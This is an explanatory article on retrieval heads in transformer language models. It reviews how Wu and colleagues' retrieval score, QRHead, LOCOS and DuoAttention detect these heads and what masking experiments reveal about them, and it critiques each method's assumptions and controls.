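Negative heads lower the score of a word that is already in the text. To answer a question about a long document, a model must instead find the relevant passage and raise the scores of its words. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that do this and named them retrieval heads. They tested models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen1.5 and 01.AI's Yi families, and published a revised version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

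### The needle-in-a-haystack test

A needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a model can answer a question about a short passage, the needle, placed in a long unrelated text. According to the needle in Wu and colleagues' main example, San Francisco's top activity is eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the weather is sunny. The model then has to answer what the best thing to do in the city is.

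The test measures retrieval only if the model cannot answer without the needle. For example, a model might suggest the Golden Gate Bridge based on its training data instead of the needle. Wu and colleagues therefore chose needles unrelated to the surrounding text and checked by hand that the models could not answer from memory.

For each model, they used three sets of question, needle and surrounding text. They varied the length of the text in 20 steps from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at 10 depths for each length, which makes about 600 tests per model. These tests are far from independent, because each needle appears in about 200 of them. In a separate check on Mistral 7B, however, raising the number of needles from 10 to 100 did not change which heads the method found.

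### The retrieval score

While the model writes its answer, the method records where each head attends at every step. A head gets credit for a token if it meets two conditions:

1. The token the model is generating belongs to the needle.
2. The position that receives most of the head's attention lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The retrieval score of head $h$ on one test is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

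where $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which the head gets credit. If the needle has ten tokens and the head attends most to the right one for nine of them, the score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over all the tests and counted it as a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1.

A head can average 0.1 by matching one token in ten on every test, or by matching the whole needle on one test in ten and nothing on the rest. The paper explains the threshold in both ways.

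A more serious limitation is that the score depends only on attention, not on what the head writes. A copy-suppression head like L10H7 attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict. This satisfies the second condition, so such a head could have a high retrieval score while lowering the logits of the needle's words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows that the score agrees with a measure of the head's effect on the logits under certain assumptions, including that the head copies the token it attends to.

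The score also misses heads that find the right passage but help the model paraphrase it rather than copy it. Later work, including *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), tries to address this.

### How retrieval heads relate to induction heads

Retrieval heads and induction heads both help a model repeat something from its input. Wu and colleagues say they did not merely rediscover induction heads, because they studied larger models and looked at factual accuracy on long texts rather than at how models learn from examples in the prompt. Both reasons are about how researchers studied the heads, so they don't establish whether the heads themselves differ.

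By definition, an induction head must find its token by matching a prefix and must raise that token's logit, whereas a retrieval head must attend to the right needle token but can find it by any method.

An induction head could therefore earn a high retrieval score. Suppose the model has written "eat a" and is about to write "sandwich". An induction head attends to the token after an earlier "a" and gets credit if that token is the needle's "sandwich". Once the model has started reciting the needle, the same step works for most of the answer. Starting the answer is harder because the model must first use the question to find the needle.

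Matching a single token would also be unreliable in a text of 50,000 tokens, where "a" occurs many times before different words. Real induction heads can use more context than that. In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with a rule based on exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss that the heads normally save. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

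In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that ambiguous matches cause errors in much larger models too. They asked Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models to copy scrambled Lorem Ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Copying errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph.

Veitsman and colleagues also state that retrieval heads include induction heads and what they call anti-induction heads as special cases. Their anti-induction heads help the model fetch the token to the left of an earlier occurrence of the current token, as it must when copying a list backwards. These heads are unrelated to the anti-induction heads described earlier, which lower a token's logit.

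The claim holds if "retrieval head" means any head that carries information from the text into the answer, but not under Wu and colleagues' formula. A backward-copying head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, where a previous-token head has already stored the preceding token. Because the attended token differs from the one the model generates, the formula does not count this as retrieval.

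The same problem affects concept induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues identified alongside heads that copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy whole words or names that span several tokens. To find them, Feucht and colleagues put a multi-token word after a sequence of random tokens, repeated the random tokens, and measured how much each head's output raised the probability of the word's second token. They measured this before the model had produced the first token, so a head that scores well probably carries more than the next token.

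Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to copy the word, token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads attend to "ane". Only the token induction heads would meet Wu and colleagues' second condition at that step, so the retrieval score should favour them, even though a concept induction head may carry the same word.

Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the top concept induction heads and the top token induction heads, and the two scores did not correlate. Removing concept induction heads impaired translation and synonym production but left verbatim copying intact. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it should have copied word for word.

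At least one head, L11H2, seems to appear in both lines of research. It has the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7b. In their plot, Wu and colleagues label the same layer and head number among the strongest retrieval heads in a long-context version of that model. Because that version is derived from Llama-2-7b, the numbers should refer to the same head if both papers' numbering starts at zero. L11H2 also attends to the ends of words more than most token induction heads do. Neither study measured how much the full sets of heads overlap.

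### How many heads pass the threshold

Wu and colleagues tested eleven models, but several of them are modified versions of others:

| Family | Base model | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K (longer context), Llama-2-13B-64K (larger, longer context) |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (chat), Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 (mixture of experts) |
| Yi | Yi-6B | Yi-6B-200K (longer context), Yi-34B-200K (larger, longer context) |
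| Qwen1.5 | Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (chat) |

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its layers has several feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token. Wu and colleagues presume that Mistral AI built it by copying the feed-forward networks of Mistral 7B and training further. If so, the eleven models come from about six separate training runs.

All eleven have retrieval heads. The table below shows the range across models. The last row is part of the row above it.

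| Average retrieval score | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% |
| Above 0 but no more than 0.1 | 25–52% |
| Above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.1–0.8% |

The paper is inconsistent about these shares. According to the abstract, less than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, which is below the top of the 3–6% range. In the main figure's caption, the share of heads that score above 0.5 is less than 5% in the 2024 version and less than 1% in the 2025 version. The 1% limit matches the table, but according to the same 2025 caption, about 2.6% plus 0.6% of heads in Llama-2-7B-80K retrieve more than half the time. Probably 2.6% score between 0.1 and 0.5 and another 0.6% score above 0.5, which would make about 33 retrieval heads among the model's 1,024, about 6 of them strong.

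Wu and colleagues stress that the share of retrieval heads stays near 5% in models of very different sizes. However, a similar share is only weak evidence that the heads work the same way.

Retrieval heads also vary in how selective they are. To measure this, Wu and colleagues defined activation frequency as the share of tests in which a head gets credit for at least one token. A head with a high activation frequency and a low retrieval score responds to almost every needle but only to certain parts of it, such as "in Dolores Park". In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads were active in every test.

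Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads, three times as many, although both models have 1,024 heads. Two models can therefore have a similar share of retrieval heads but differ in how many respond reliably. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) examines this variation step by step and finds that the heads in use at a given step overlap little with a fixed list of top heads.

### What happens when the heads are removed

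The retrieval score measures only attention, so the evidence that these heads help the model answer comes from masking, which removes a head's output. Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of retrieval score and compared the result with masking the same number of random heads. They used new needles so that the result would not depend on how the heads performed on the original three.

Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 out of 100 on the needle test with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Masking 50 retrieval heads brought the scores of Llama-2-7B-80K, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-6B-200K below 50, while masking 50 random heads lowered them far less. The results were similar in Jamba, a model from AI21 Labs that combines attention with another type of layer. The masking curves include no Qwen model, so the causal evidence covers three of the four families.

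This is strong evidence that the group as a whole matters for retrieval, though it does not show that every head in the group helps. It also makes it unlikely that most of the top heads are copy-suppression heads, since removing those should not stop the model from retrieving the needle.

The comparison with random heads is a fairly weak control. Around half or more of a model's heads score zero. A random 50 would include only two or three retrieval heads, and many of the others may do little on this kind of prompt. A stricter control would match the masked heads for layer and for how sharply they attend, as *Copying Before Suppression* did for its copying heads in Pythia.

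If Llama-2-7B-80K has about 33 heads above the threshold, masking 50 heads also removes about 17 that do not count as retrieval heads. Later experiments mask 100 heads, about three times as many as pass the threshold in that model.

### Three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues describe three ways in which a model fails the needle test:

- In incomplete retrieval, the model gives only part of the needle. In one case, it mentions Dolores Park and the sunny day but leaves out the sandwich.
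- In hallucination, the model makes up an answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The retrieval heads then attend mostly to the first tokens of the input, where heads often direct attention when they have nothing useful to read.
- In wrong extraction, the model repeats something irrelevant from the surrounding text. This happens even without masking, when retrieval heads attend to the wrong passage.

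After Wu and colleagues masked the heads that score above about 0.4, the model began to give incomplete answers. The weaker heads still retrieved parts of the needle. As more heads were masked, the model hallucinated more often until it could no longer retrieve anything. This gradual decline fits the finding that many heads respond to only part of a needle. It also means that masking a single head would probably understate its contribution.

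Hallucination correlates with attention to the first tokens, but this does not show that the attention causes hallucination. A retrieval head might attend there because an earlier part of the model failed to find the needle.

Wu and colleagues also claim that masking retrieval heads affects factual accuracy but not fluency. Their main example supports this, since the masked model recommends going to the beach in a normal sentence. Other examples, with 100 heads masked, do not support it, and masking this many heads seems to damage more than retrieval. When asked about an invented desert with glowing sands, the model replied with a confused sentence about gnomes that ended in "a key to D Vixen".

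### Question answering

To test a more realistic task, Wu and colleagues took paragraphs from recent news articles and had GPT-4 write questions about them. The articles were too new for the model being tested to have learned the answers in training. All the experiments on question answering and reasoning used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

They scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The score was 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100 masked. The unmasked model and the two runs with random heads masked all scored between 55.4 and 56.7.

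Wu and colleagues report reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%. These figures are in points and match the gaps between masking retrieval heads and masking random ones. The relative reductions are about 16% and 42%. Even with 50 heads masked, the model kept most of its ability to answer, so news questions seem to depend less on these heads than reciting a needle does.

In the few examples Wu and colleagues give, masking 100 retrieval heads also ruined the model's paraphrases. They take this as evidence that the heads do more than copy word for word. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest some caution, because removing 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7b led to paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues' examples are too few to establish whether the top 100 retrieval heads include heads that carry meaning or whether losing so many heads causes general damage.

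### Chain-of-thought reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step may require a number or fact from the question, so Wu and colleagues expected retrieval heads to matter more here than when the model answers directly. They tested this on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts). The table shows accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and F1 for MuSiQue.

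| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue with reasoning | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
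| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

Masking 100 retrieval heads had the clearest effect on GSM8K with reasoning, where the model solved almost nothing. When it made mistakes, it often ignored part of the question. In one problem, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes for a total of $243. The masked model left out the shoes and answered $125.

But masking 100 random heads also cut accuracy on this task, from 45.1% to 21.3%, about the same as masking 50 retrieval heads. Losing many heads of any kind therefore seems to disrupt long chains of reasoning, so only the difference between masking retrieval heads and masking random heads is evidence about retrieval. On GSM8K, that difference is 12.3 points for 50 heads and 19.3 for 100.

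Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads matter little when the model answers directly. The GSM8K results can't support this, because the unmasked model solved only 2.5% of the problems without reasoning, so its score could hardly fall. MMLU is a better test because the unmasked model scored 57.0% without reasoning. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it still scored 54.0%, at most a fraction of a point below its score with random heads masked.

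Answering an MMLU question directly requires reading the question and the options. Mistral could still do this with its top retrieval heads masked, so those heads are not its only way of using its input. They may matter most when the model has to copy exact details into the text it is writing.

The effects on MuSiQue are too small to conclude much from. The model did better without reasoning in every condition, and when it didn't reason, masking random heads hurt it slightly more than masking retrieval heads did.

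### Access to the whole text

Retrieval heads work only if they can attend to the needle wherever it is. Wu and colleagues note that the first version of Mistral 7B, which limited attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, failed the needle test. The second version used full attention and passed. This fits their explanation, but the two versions may also differ in other ways.

If only about 5% of heads need the full text, models could run with much less memory. At each layer, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-2-7B, these take up more than 50 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, compared with less than 1 gigabyte at 2,000. Wu and colleagues suggested deleting most of the keys and values for the other heads but did not test the idea.

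### High correlations within families

Wu and colleagues also asked whether later training creates new retrieval heads or reuses old ones. They correlated the scores of heads with the same layer and head number in two models:

| Base model | Derived model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 0.91 |

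The heads that retrieve in the derived model are therefore mostly the ones that retrieved in the base model, which is why Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads "intrinsic". Their clearest case is Llama-2-7B, because it was originally trained on contexts of only about 4,000 tokens and still had mostly the same retrieval heads after training on much longer texts.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) supports this with checkpoints from long-context training. After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the top 30 retrieval heads were the same as before. Between later checkpoints, the overlap stayed above 93%. Small changes could still add up over many checkpoints, but the training seems mainly to strengthen existing heads.

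These correlations show that retrieval heads survive further training, but they don't show that the heads develop independently in different models. The 0.91 correlation also supports the assumption that Mixtral descends from Mistral 7B, because such close agreement would be very unlikely if Mixtral had been trained from scratch.

### Why correlations between families are near zero

Between families, the correlations ranged from −0.022 to 0.044. Wu and colleagues attribute these near-zero values to different pretraining and describe the retrieval heads of different families as clearly distinct. That conclusion does not follow, because the calculation matches heads by index, which is arbitrary in models trained separately.

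For example, suppose a layer has four heads with retrieval scores of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. Renumbering the heads so that the strong one comes third changes the list to 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. The layer still computes the same thing, but the correlation between the two lists of scores is −0.33. With a thousand heads and only a few strong ones, random renumbering would give a correlation close to zero.

Two models with retrieval heads in the same layers might show a small positive correlation. For a strong correlation, each strong head in one model would also have to line up with a strong head among the 32 in the corresponding layer of the other. In Wu and colleagues' plot, the heads labelled among the strongest are in layers 6 to 19 of Llama-2-7B-80K and layers 11 to 23 of Yi-6B-200K, ranges that overlap but don't match closely. The correlations do not include Yi.

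Comparisons with Qwen1.5-14B have a further problem because many of its heads have no counterpart with the same number in Llama-2-7B or Mistral 7B. Qwen1.5-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, whereas the other two models have 32 layers of 32. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they paired the heads.

Pairing each head with its best match, as Bali and colleagues did, would avoid these problems. Without a step like this, the correlation should be near zero whether the retrieval heads of two families work identically or completely differently.

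## Detecting retrieval heads when the answer is not copied word for word

Wu and colleagues' retrieval score gives a head credit only when it attends to the same token that the model is generating. Suppose a long document contains the sentence "Ilse's new office overlooks the Colosseum", and the model is asked which country Ilse works in. The answer, "Italy", appears nowhere in the document, so no head would get credit, not even one that attends to "Colosseum" and raises the logit of "Italy".

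*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) compares retrieval scores on the ordinary needle test with scores on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the model has to understand the needle and cannot rely on matching words. The top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on the ordinary test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

NoLiMa is still a milder case than the question about Ilse, whose answer, "Italy", does not appear in the text. In one NoLiMa example, the model must answer "Yuki" from a needle that mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki. The name can't be inferred from the museum, so it must be somewhere in the text. The inference is mostly in connecting the question to the needle.

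### QRHead: attention from the question

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measure attention while the model reads the question, before it writes anything. The model receives a set of documents followed by a question, and the researchers know which documents are relevant. A head's score on one example is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\; \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}$$

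where $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant documents, and $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$. A score of 0.4 means that the question's tokens give the relevant documents 40% of their attention on average. Zhang and colleagues average this over a set of examples and call the highest-scoring heads QRHeads.

The method needs no written answer, so it works equally well whether the answer is a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference. It also needs little data. Zhang and colleagues used either 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark or 128 questions from Natural Questions, which pairs questions with source passages. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

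In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 heads by the original retrieval score. When they compared the top 64, 32 heads overlapped. Two random lists drawn from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 1 and 4 heads respectively, so the two scores are clearly related. They seem to differ more in how they rank the heads than in which heads they identify.

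Sampling noise does not explain the disagreement. When the researchers repeated the detection on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting top-64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 50 to 57 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Masking gives the best evidence that QRHeads matter. Llama-3.1-8B failed the ordinary needle test almost completely with its top 32 QRHeads masked, while masking its top 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the original retrieval score comes from the needle test. One possible reason is that the model has to find the needle before it can copy it, and heads that find it get higher QRscores. The difference was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was clear with 16 heads masked but narrowed with 32.

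### What QRHeads are useful for

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to build a search tool. The model processes all the documents and the question in one pass, and the tool scores each document by how much attention it gets from 16 QRHeads (32 in the 70B model). To remove attention unrelated to the question, the tool subtracts the score each document gets when the question is replaced with "N/A". It then ranks the documents, and the model answers from the top few alone.

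This improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by more than 10% over reading the full text, both on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, where the model judges whether claims about a book are true. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 28.1% to 48.6% on LongMemEval but not on CLIPPER, where it scored 25.2% with the full text and at most 24.4% with the selected chapters. It found the right chapters almost as often as the 70B model did, so it probably had trouble using them.

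The researchers changed both the scoring formula and the detection data, and the table below separates the effects of the two changes. It shows how well 16 heads chosen in each way rank documents, measured by recall on LongMemEval and by nDCG@10 (a measure of ranking quality) on BEIR, a collection of search tasks. Higher is better for both.

| Score | Detection data | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
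|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRscore | Needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRscore | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new formula, except on LongMemEval with Llama, where natural data contributes slightly more. However, this comparison favours QRscore because the search tool ranks documents by the attention they get from the question, the same quantity QRscore uses to choose the heads. The results therefore show that QRHeads are good for searching, but give less evidence about how the model itself produces an answer.

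One of QRscore's two main weaknesses is that it ignores attention to irrelevant documents, as *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) points out. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.50 to an irrelevant one, while another gives them 0.20 and 0.02. QRscore ranks the first head higher, even though ranking the documents by that head's attention would put the irrelevant one first.

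Like the original score, QRscore uses only attention, so it does not measure whether a head passes on anything useful from the documents it attends to.

### LOCOS: what a head writes towards the answer

Gema and colleagues developed logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS) to measure what heads write. It needs a text with a needle at a known position, a question and the correct answer. When the model is about to write answer token $y$ at position $i$, the amount that a head adds to the logit of $y$ by reading position $j$ is

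$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O W_V\, x_j$$

apart from layer normalisation. McDougall and colleagues' web-text score for copy suppression uses the same product with the sign reversed, applied to the token the model is predicting.

LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text:

$$S = \sum_{j \in N} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{|N|}{n - |N|} \sum_{j \notin N} \phi_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the set of needle positions and $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The final score averages $S$ over all correct answer tokens, using only tests where the model's response contained more than half of the answer's words.

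The scaling matters a lot in long texts. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, while the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3. Scaled to the needle's length, the rest of the text counts for only 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. This score is high because the needle contributes far more per token than the other text does, even though the other text provides most of the head's total support for the answer.

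### Results on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo 3.1 (32 billion). They ablated the top heads by replacing each head's query vector with an average one, so the head still produces output but its query no longer adapts its attention to the text. They then measured ROUGE-L, which here is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the response contains in the right order.

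The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new NoLiMa questions. Without ablation, the model scored 0.401.

| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| LOCOS with attention in place of logit contribution | Not reported | 0.148 |
| Original score, ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Original score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

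Ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced ROUGE-L to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

The gap between 0.000 and 0.292 overstates the benefit of measuring what heads write, because LOCOS also differs from the original score in other ways. The attention-only version makes the same comparison as LOCOS between the needle and the rest of the text, and it already lowers the result from 0.292 to 0.148, about half of the gap.

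The benefit also varies between models. Ablating the heads selected by LOCOS did more damage than ablating those selected by the attention-only version in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and about the same in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B it did less damage, with ROUGE-L at 0.369 after 20 heads were ablated, compared with 0.118 for the attention-only version. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for processing in later layers, but this only partly closed the gap and made the method worse at choosing the top heads.

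Ablating LOCOS heads also harmed performance on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, although less than on NoLiMa, so these heads are not limited to inference.

The results on two other benchmarks were more mixed. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. But ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, ablating the original retrieval heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo.

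### Controls on recall and arithmetic

Ablating 50 heads could damage a model's general abilities. To check this, Gema and colleagues asked questions that can be answered without a long text, such as which country Paris belongs to, who the mother of Jesus is, and what 47 + 23 is. Accuracy on these questions stayed near its original level, while performance on NoLiMa collapsed.

This is good evidence that the ablation does not destroy the model's general abilities. The arithmetic result shows that LOCOS heads are not necessary for every use of the input, since the model has to read both numbers from the prompt. However, the control prompts are short, so the ablation could still do broader damage to how the model handles long texts.

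Ablating the heads LOCOS picks may also be a circular test, because LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, and we would expect removing them to make the answer less likely. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the needle. This had little effect on NoLiMa performance.

A head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit, as Gema and colleagues acknowledge in their mathematical analysis. This makes the control weaker than it looks. If many of the bottom 50 heads work this way, as copy-suppression heads would, removing them should not harm the answer. A better control would ablate heads that raise the answer's logit just as much by reading other parts of the text.

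### What LOCOS can miss

LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it would miss a head that finds the right passage for later heads, or one whose output supports the answer only after a feed-forward network has processed it. LOCOS may therefore favour late layers, whose output goes through less processing before the unembedding. In the Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values were all in the last quarter of the layers. In Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the top ten were much more spread out.

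Gema and colleagues checked individual heads with activation patching. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's normal output and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. The ten heads that scored highest on this test were also mostly in late layers, so the concentration there is probably not just a side effect of the formula. But only two of these ten were also among the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B.

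This small overlap means that LOCOS is better at finding a group of heads that matters than at ranking single heads. Patching is also limited, because restoring one head may have little effect if the answer depends on several heads working together.

### DuoAttention: which heads need the whole text

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce the memory that keys and values take up in long texts. It defines a retrieval head as one where restricting the head's attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones significantly changes the model's output. It calls all other heads streaming heads.

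To find them, Xiao and colleagues give each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of its output:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1. The model then reads book text containing ten random 32-word passkeys and has to recall them at the end. Training changes only the gates and minimises

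$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.05 \sum |\alpha|$$

The first term measures how much the model's final hidden states differ from the original model's while it recalls the passkeys. The second term pushes every gate towards zero. A gate therefore stays high only if limiting that head would noticeably disturb the recall. After 2,000 training steps, the heads with the highest gates continue to attend to the full text, and the others become streaming heads.

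In a test on Mistral-7B, heads chosen this way preserved passkey recall significantly better than heads chosen by their attention patterns. Xiao and colleagues found that a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts kept nearly its full long-text performance with 25% of its heads as retrieval heads, and a similarly adapted Llama-3-8B did so with 50%.

### Why 25–50% does not contradict a few percent

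Wu and colleagues counted only 3–6% of heads as retrieval heads, whereas Xiao and colleagues used 25% and 50%. The figures differ partly because Wu and colleagues applied a fixed threshold and counted the heads that passed. Xiao and colleagues instead chose what share of heads to keep and checked that performance held up, so their percentages are workable settings rather than counts of a natural category.

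The unit being counted also differs in Llama-3-8B, where four heads share each set of keys and values, so DuoAttention has to keep the whole text for all four or limit all four. The model has 1,024 heads in 256 groups. If 5% of the heads (about 51) needed the whole text and each was in a different group, 51 groups, or 20%, would have to keep it. Grouping could explain a large part of the higher percentage in Llama-3-8B, but not all of it. It cannot explain any of the percentage in Llama-2-7B, where heads do not share keys and values.

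The main reason is that the methods measure different things. The original score picks out heads that attend to the exact token being copied. DuoAttention picks out heads that change the result when they lose access to the middle of the text. These include heads that help locate a passkey and heads that each contribute a little. In Wu and colleagues' results, a further 25–52% of heads scored above zero but not above 0.1, so a much larger group takes some part in copying. Nobody has shown that these are the heads DuoAttention keeps.

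A low gate also does not prove that a head never retrieves anything. If two heads do the same job, the penalty on gates tends to lower one head's gate during training.

DuoAttention does not specifically detect inference either. Its definition of a retrieval head would cover one that reads "Colosseum" and supports the answer "Italy", but its training task is word-for-word recall, so a head that matters only for inference could end up with a low gate. DuoAttention still performed about as well as full attention on most tasks in LongBench, a broader set of long-text tasks, which suggests this is not a serious problem in practice.

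### Three scores on one question

The question about Ilse shows how the copy-based, attention-based and write-based scores can select different heads. The table describes four invented heads in a model reading a 3,000-token document, where the sentence about the Colosseum is 10 tokens long. The two "Italy" columns show how much each head adds to the logit for "Italy" when the model is about to answer.

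| Invented head | Token it attends to most when answering | Question's attention to the sentence (QRscore) | Added to "Italy" from the sentence | Added to "Italy" from all other text | LOCOS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring | "Colosseum" | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Searching | "office" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | First token of the document | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic | "Europe", in another passage | 0.02 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.01 |

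The original retrieval score is zero for all four, because no head can attend to "Italy" in a text that doesn't contain it. If the question were what Ilse's office overlooks, the copying head would attend to "Colosseum" when the model wrote that word and would get the full score.

QRscore selects the searching head, which connects the question to the right sentence but adds nothing directly to "Italy". LOCOS selects the inferring head. The topic head adds the most to "Italy" overall, but LOCOS scores it near zero because its contribution comes from text unrelated to Ilse.

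Neither choice is wrong. The inferring head may depend on information from the searching head, in which case removing either would spoil the answer. The model could also answer without an inferring head. A head might carry "Colosseum" to the end of the prompt, and a later feed-forward network might supply the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy. LOCOS would then give every head involved a low score.

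### How much the choice of detector matters

No single experiment ranks all of these methods. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with the original score and with their own attention-only version, but not with QRscore. They found that the heads they identified outperformed the original ones, as did Zhang and colleagues, but the two groups used different models and tests.

Even small changes to a score can alter the result. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) simplified the original score to need only one pass through the model. In OLMo, the simplified score's correlation with a stricter copying score was only 0.54. The number of heads above the threshold also varied with the texts, from 81 to 95 in OLMo and from 58 to 64 in Qwen.

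All these methods are also limited by producing one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* compared the heads active at neighbouring steps while a model wrote its answer. The average overlap was only 0.28 to 0.51, depending on the setting, where overlap is the number of heads active at both steps divided by the number active at either. A head that is essential for one word of an answer could therefore have a modest average score.

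A difference between models in the number or position of retrieval heads is hard to interpret unless the researchers used the same score, threshold and texts for every model.

### Retrieval heads for images

Vision-language models turn an image into a sequence of tokens, each covering a small patch, so the same heads can attend to both text and images. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) extends the original retrieval score to words that appear inside images. Ordinary pictures have no word to copy, so researchers have to mark the relevant region instead.

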